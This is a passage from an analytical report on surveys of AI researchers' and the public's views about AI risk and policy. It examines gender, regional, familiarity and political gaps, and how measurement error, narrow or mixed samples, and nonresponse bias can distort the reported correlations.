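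Policy views may also affect where people work. In the 2019 survey, 31% of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on them. Researchers leaving employers they disagree with could create a gap between sectors even if employers never changed anyone's mind. None of these employer comparisons controls for beliefs about AI.

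### Gender

Women in the Pew survey were less optimistic about AI than men and wanted more control over it. The overall results imply that about a quarter of the experts were women, which makes it possible to estimate the correlations:

| Answer | Men | Women | Size of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 63% | 36% | 0.24 |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 53% | 30% | 0.20 |
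| AI will benefit them personally | 81% | 64% | 0.17 |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 54% | 67% | 0.11 |

Gender accounts for about 6% of the variation in optimism about AI's effect on the country, but only about 1% of the variation in wanting more control. Wanting more control is only loosely related to wanting regulation, since a setting that turns off an AI feature might satisfy someone who opposes new laws.

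Optimism alone probably doesn't explain the gender gap in the wish for control. If it did, the correlation between gender and that wish would equal the correlation between gender and optimism (0.24) multiplied by the correlation between optimism and the wish. To produce 0.11, optimism and the wish for control would have to correlate at nearly −0.5, which is stronger than the 0.33 that Bao found between perceived risk and dissatisfaction with existing rules. The rest of the gap probably comes from other beliefs, such as worries about particular harms, or from something other than beliefs about AI.

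O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people. Almost all respondents agreed, and women agreed significantly more strongly. The paper shows the breakdown only in a chart, but such broad agreement limits how much gender can explain. For example, if 98% of women and 93% of men agreed, the correlation between gender and agreement would be about 0.08.

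Women were also twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry about AI (8% against 4%). Someone who worries about biased systems has a reason to want regulators to look at different groups separately. O'Donovan and colleagues compared men and women without adjusting for their worries, so the paper does not show whether women and men with the same worries would still disagree.

Zhang and colleagues found the clearest gender gap in a policy preference. Women supported giving safety research higher priority more strongly than men did, by about half a point on a five-point scale, or roughly half a standard deviation, after adjusting for familiarity with safety research, region and workplace. About nine in ten respondents were men, so gender accounts for only about 2% of the overall variation, and with so few women the true gap could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 points. Women also considered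 it more important for companies and governments to manage a range of problems with AI, by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Zhang and colleagues did not adjust these gaps for timelines or risk estimates. Bao's data allow gaps in satisfaction with existing rules to be adjusted for perceived risks and benefits, but even without that adjustment, age and gender together explained only about 1% of the variation in satisfaction.

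### Country

Where researchers studied has a stronger link with their views on open release than any belief measured in the surveys of researchers. Zhang and colleagues grouped respondents by the region of their first degree:

| Region of first degree | How openly to share trained models (0 to 5) | Support for work on surveillance tools (−2 to 2) | Importance of preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy (0 to 3) |
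|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4.04 | −0.03 | 2.39 |
| Europe | 3.29 | −0.52 | 2.81 |
| North America | 3.16 | −0.41 | 2.52 |

Region accounts for about 11% of the variation in views on sharing trained models, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.34. The comparison includes only 120 people, and the regional gap is the largest among the seven parts of research, so another survey would probably find a smaller one. Chance alone would still be unlikely to produce a gap this large. The 18 respondents who studied in China averaged 3.67, so those from the rest of Asia averaged about 4.3.

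Beliefs about AI do not easily explain the gap in willingness to share trained models. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia had shorter timelines than others and higher risk estimates than those who took theirs in North America. If short timelines and high risk estimates led people to want less openness, Asian-educated researchers should have been the least willing to share models, and adjusting for these beliefs would widen the gap. The two surveys took place four years apart and reached different people, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it points against the common assumption that beliefs explain such gaps. One possible reason for the gap is that researchers who expect to rely on models built elsewhere have more to gain from openness.

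On surveillance, researchers' concerns and policy views match more closely. Those who studied in Europe placed the most importance on preventing privacy-violating surveillance and were the most opposed to work on surveillance tools. Those who studied in Asia were the least concerned and, on average, almost neutral about such work. Region of study accounts for about 3% of the variation in support for this work. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether equally concerned researchers from different regions still disagreed about the tools.

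Trust in governments may explain some national differences. Researchers rated how much they trusted governments to shape AI in the public interest on a scale from 0 to 3. Those who studied in China gave the Chinese government an average of 1.30, while those who studied in the United States gave it 0.14. Those who studied in Europe gave the government of the country where they worked an average of 1.64, compared with 1.17 among those who studied in North America. Each average comes from fewer than 30 people, but the results suggest that two researchers who fear AI equally could answer a question about "government regulation" differently because they have different governments in mind.

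O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference on any major issue between researchers based in the United Kingdom and the rest. About 400 respondents worked there, enough to give a good chance of detecting gaps of about seven percentage points. All respondents had published and answered in English, which may have left out the researchers whose views differ most from those of their British colleagues.

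### Familiarity with safety research

Field asked respondents how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the claim that systems with different goals will tend to seek similar means, such as self-preservation. Nearly two thirds had never heard of that term or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief, though in a sample this small the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.42 to −0.02.

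The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% (probably about three people out of 20) agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that exposure to safety arguments persuades people, and that many sceptics may not know those arguments. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, and sceptics may stop reading if they find the first arguments weak. Field's reading experiment was too small, and its texts too short, to show what months of study would do. A long course with places allocated by lottery would be a better test.

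The correlation may also come mostly from the few safety researchers in the sample. They need to know the terms for their work, and they were far less likely than others to call the risks overstated. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence were two standard deviations above everyone else's, and familiarity and belief were unrelated among the other respondents, the whole sample would still show a correlation of about −0.21, almost as strong as the one Field found. Recalculating it for academics and industry staff alone would show whether the correlation holds outside the safety profession.

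A factor that is linked to a belief may also not be linked to a policy view. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they asked about both familiarity with safety research and policy preferences. Researchers who knew more about safety research were somewhat more likely to want it to have higher priority and to support review before publication (both correlations were about 0.12). Familiarity accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in each of these preferences. It had no significant relation to how openly researchers wanted to share their work.

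The link between familiarity with safety research and support for review barely changed when Zhang and colleagues added views on the priority of safety research to the model. So researchers familiar with safety research do not support review simply because they want more of that research. They may know of specific cases where discussion before publication would have helped. This model comes close to controlling for beliefs, but the added variable is itself a policy preference, and the model does not include timelines or risk estimates.

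In Bao's data, reading about AI's ethics and social effects, a habit related to familiarity, still explained about 2% of the variation in satisfaction with existing rules after controlling for beliefs about AI's risks and benefits. Scientists may learn from such reading what the current rules leave out, but those already unhappy with the rules may also read more.

### Politics among the public

Walter and colleagues found that Americans' views of AI science were less politicised than their views of climate science. They asked a national panel to rate scientists on qualities such as competence, honesty and caution about unintended consequences. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists in 2023. For AI scientists, it explained 7% in 2024 and 2% in 2025.

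Besides asking for opinions about scientists, Walter and colleagues asked about a policy preference, support for federal research funding. When the model included ratings of the scientists, ideology significantly predicted support for funding climate science but not AI research. People who thought AI science was beneficial were more likely to support funding it, whatever their ideology. This is one of the few models of a policy view that include both politics and beliefs, but people who want the government to fund AI research may also want strict rules for AI companies.

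McClain and colleagues found that 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. That gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09, so party accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Liberals also rated AI scientists more highly than conservatives did, so trust in the people who build AI need not reduce support for regulating it. These results are for the general public, but Bao also found weak links between ideology and perceptions of AI among AI scientists.

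## How sampling, wording and measurement error change the results

Most of the correlations reported so far are weak, perhaps partly because of careless answers and narrow samples. Mixed samples and overlapping questions can make a correlation look stronger than it is, so a published correlation may be too weak or too strong.

### Unstable answers

A question's reliability is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects lasting differences between people. The rest is error, such as guesses and misreadings. If the errors in two answers are unrelated to each other and to people's real views, then:

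observed r = true r × √(reliability of one answer × reliability of the other)

Suppose that risk estimates and support for a slowdown truly correlate at 0.5, and that each question has a reliability of 0.6. The survey would show a correlation of 0.3, and R² would fall from 25% to 9%.

Dividing a published correlation by the same square root gives an estimate of the true correlation. The table shows this estimate for three earlier results, using assumed reliabilities because the real ones are unknown. It shows the correlations without their signs.

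| Link | Published r (R²) | If both reliabilities are 0.8 | If both are 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk and dissatisfaction with existing rules (Bao) | 0.33 (11%) | 0.41 (17%) | 0.55 (30%) |
| Priority for safety research and support for review (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.19 (4%) | 0.24 (6%) | 0.32 (10%) |
| Plausible catastrophe and views on release (NLP Metasurvey, upper limit) | 0.28 (8%) | 0.35 (12%) | 0.47 (22%) |

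Measurement error in a belief question can also make other predictors in a regression look more important than they are. Suppose that politics affects support for a slowdown only through a belief, and that the belief correlates at 0.5 with both politics and support. With a perfect measure of the belief, adding politics to the regression explains no more of the variance in support. If the belief question has a reliability of 0.6, adding politics appears to explain about one more percentage point.

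The best evidence of unstable answers is the gap in the 2023 AI Impacts survey between the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task (2047) and every occupation (2116). Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years in all three of their surveys and do not know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

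The gap between the two wordings does not measure how reliable the questions are. If asking about occupations added 69 years to everyone's answer, the same people would still have the shortest timelines, and correlations with policy views would not change. The wording weakens a correlation if it shifts some people's answers more than others', or if an analyst combines answers to both versions. If half the sample answered each version and the average answers were two standard deviations apart, combining them would shrink a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.35.

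Measuring the reliability of risk estimates requires asking the same person similar questions. In the AI Impacts survey, nearly everyone gave a probability for an extremely bad outcome and also answered one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. The correlation between the two answers would be a rough estimate of their reliability. Open-source code from an earlier reanalysis of the survey is available through AI Impacts' web page for the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

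The overall results suggest a good deal of inconsistency. Among all respondents, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, while 51% of the random subset asked about losing control of AI gave that at least 10%. If the subset resembled the whole sample, at least 13% of it gave losing control 10% or more but gave an extremely bad outcome less than 10%. Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control also cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route. But the median answer was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the general question, which went to different people.

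Other answers are also hard to reconcile. About 200 respondents gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi objects to the median answer of 10% for the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence. High-level machine intelligence by definition already beats people at every task, but a respondent could defend the answer by distinguishing "better" from "vastly better". Katja Grace, defending the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, accepts that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when the framing of a question changes.

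### Samples that are too narrow

Imagine a survey that reaches only people who already worry about AI, whose risk estimates vary half as much as those of researchers in general. It finds a correlation of 0.25 between risk estimates and support for a slowdown. The standard correction for range restriction uses *u*, the standard deviation among all researchers divided by the standard deviation in the sample:

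corrected r = *u* × r / √(1 − r² + *u*² × r²)

Here *u* is 2, so the corrected correlation is 0.46, and R² rises from 6% to 21%. The correction assumes that the survey selected people only by their risk estimates, and that support rises with those estimates at the same rate and with the same scatter across the whole range. The correction would overstate the correlation if support rose less steeply with risk estimates among unworried people than among worried ones.

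The correction needed depends on how much people's answers vary, not on how worried they are on average. Results from a worried group may need little correction if its members disagree widely, as attendees did at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security.

Recruiting people from the two extremes of a debate can inflate a correlation, and the same formula can correct for this. If the sample's standard deviation is twice the population's, a correlation of 0.46 in the sample would correspond to only 0.25 among AI researchers in general.

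### Mixed groups and overlapping questions

Pooling safety staff with sceptical academics can create a correlation between beliefs and policy views that exists in neither group. Suppose beliefs and policy views are unrelated within each group, but the groups' averages differ by *d* standard deviations on both questions. If safety staff make up a share *p* of the sample, the pooled correlation is *k* / (1 + *k*), where *k* = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*².

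If safety staff make up half the sample and differ from other researchers by two within-group standard deviations in both beliefs and policy views, the correlation between beliefs and policy views is 0.5, even when the two are unrelated within each group. Beliefs would then seem to explain 25% of the variation in policy views. The correlation would be 0.26 if safety staff were a tenth of the sample, and 0.07 if they were 2%.

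AI Impacts argues that few of its respondents belong to the AI safety community, since only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A group that small would probably not change the average risk estimate much. But if safety researchers did make up a tenth of the sample, they could produce a correlation between beliefs about AI and policy preferences as large as many of those in the published surveys.

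The pooled correlation correctly describes the people in the sample, but it depends on how many of each group the survey happened to reach.

Combining different groups of researchers can also hide a link between beliefs and policy preferences. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth from automated research than researchers at leading AI companies were. If company researchers were also more opposed to regulation, perhaps because it would bind their employers, the combined sample could show no correlation even if, within each group, those who expected explosive growth were more likely to support regulation.

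Overlapping questions can also inflate correlations. The formula for measurement error assumes that the errors in two answers are unrelated, but similar wording can make them correlated. This adds a second term to the observed correlation, equal to the correlation between the errors multiplied by √((1 − first reliability) × (1 − second reliability)). If the true correlation is 0.2 and both reliabilities are 0.6, the observed correlation would be 0.12 with unrelated errors and 0.32 with errors correlated at 0.5.

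Some survey items meant to measure beliefs about AI also partly measure policy views. Field's survey statement that catastrophic risks are "overstated" is close to a policy judgement. So is an AI Impacts question about how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves, because saying that a scenario deserves concern is close to saying that society should do something about it. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have rated a scenario as concerning because it would be disastrous, because it was likely, or both. A correlation between these ratings and support for safety research would therefore be hard to interpret. A question about each scenario's probability would overlap less with policy.

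### Who takes part

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, but they analysed answers from about 4.3% of those invited. The table compares their survey with the 2023 AI Impacts survey and gives each number as a share of all invitations.

| Stage | University College London, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 20,066 |
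| Started or opened | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Analysed | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

AI Impacts included partly completed questionnaires, so it analysed more responses than were completed. Its published response rate of 15% excludes emails that bounced. It paid respondents $50, while the London team offered no payment. About 30% of the people who started the London survey did not finish, compared with 5% of those who answered at least one question in the AI Impacts survey.

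A low response rate does not by itself bias a correlation. Averages are biased if people with certain views are more likely to respond. But if two yes-or-no answers are unrelated in the population, a false correlation between them appears only if people with certain combinations of views are especially likely or unlikely to respond.

Imagine 1,000 researchers, half of whom worry about AI. Half of the worried and half of the unworried want a slowdown, so the true correlation is zero. The table shows how many of each kind would respond under three patterns:

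| Response rates | Worried, want slowdown | Worried, oppose it | Unworried, want slowdown | Unworried, oppose it | Share worried | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the worried, 10% of the rest | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 67% | 0 |
| 20% of worried people who want a slowdown, 10% of the rest | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 60% | 0.17 |
| 10% of unworried people who oppose a slowdown, 20% of the rest | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 57% | −0.17 |

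All three patterns exaggerate how many researchers are worried. The first leaves the correlation at zero, the second creates a positive one, and the third creates a negative one.

There is some evidence for both patterns that distort the correlation. AI Impacts thinks safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and many of them may both worry about AI and want a slowdown. In 2024, it also asked people who declined the survey why they had done so. Only 12 replied, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI. If unworried opponents of a slowdown stay away for that reason, the survey will understate the link between worry and support for a slowdown.

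AI Impacts tried to limit selection bias by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace and colleagues then compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. This fits a suggestion by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that such surveys might attract more junior people because they have less email to answer. But risk estimates differed little by seniority. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations.

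AI Impacts' strongest evidence on bias comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the overall median.

These tests concern averages and provide little evidence about the link between beliefs and policy views. Researchers could check whether nonresponse distorts that link by comparing people who answered the first invitation with those who needed several reminders, since late respondents may resemble people who never respond. If the correlation between risk estimates and preferred pace were similar in both groups, nonresponse would be less of a concern.

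Whom a survey invites can matter as much as who responds. Mitchell objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. If researchers there tend to doubt that AI will cause extinction but favour strict regulation because of discrimination or surveillance, leaving them out would make risk estimates seem to predict policy views better than they do.

### The dispute over extinction risk

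O'Donovan and colleagues argue that forecasts hide how divided and uncertain researchers are, and that asking for the probability of human extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. When they asked an open-ended question, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. They present this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive.

Other critics object to how AI Impacts words its questions. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that when respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, almost any result could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

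In the FAQ, Grace replies that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. She adds that even rough estimates can disprove the frequent claim that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. She concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents gave refers to literal extinction, since some wrote about other outcomes.

The 3% figure (3.4% before rounding) depends partly on how the London team sorted the answers. The team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, and had smaller categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together the five categories come to 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. Because the team used about 50 categories, even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%.

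In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the responses, says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". She points to the larger group worried about controlling advanced AI, though she still considers such fears a small part of researchers' concerns. She also notes that few of those worried about misuse described a particular case. Some could have been thinking of phishing emails and others of engineered viruses.

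The two surveys can both be right because one measured how likely respondents thought a single event was, while the other measured which of many concerns they ranked first. A researcher who gives human extinction a 10% chance might still name AI-assisted fraud as their greatest worry, because they consider it certain and already widespread or because they know someone who lost money to it.

In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of those asked about the spread of false information expressed substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the people asked about the scenarios resembled the whole sample, at least 44% of respondents did both.

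The risks that most concern experts can differ from those they rate as most severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), apparently the full report of the University of Queensland's survey of 272 experts, reports rankings for both. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when experts were asked to choose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most over the next five years, but 20th out of 24 for severity. Part of the difference may arise because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their main concerns from the full list.

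The choice of question affects how well a belief seems to predict policy views. Suppose researchers' concern about existential risk follows a bell curve and correlates at 0.5 with how strongly they support a slowdown. If only the most concerned 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry, the correlation between naming it and supporting a slowdown would be about 0.21, and R² would be 4%. A probability question with a reliability of 0.6 would give a correlation of about 0.39 and an R² of 15%, assuming the survey measured support without error.

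Asking people for a probability of extinction can be the better way to test whether fear of extinction predicts their policy views, even if their answers are poor forecasts. An open-ended question is more useful for finding out which danger they have in mind, which may matter more for policies such as open release.
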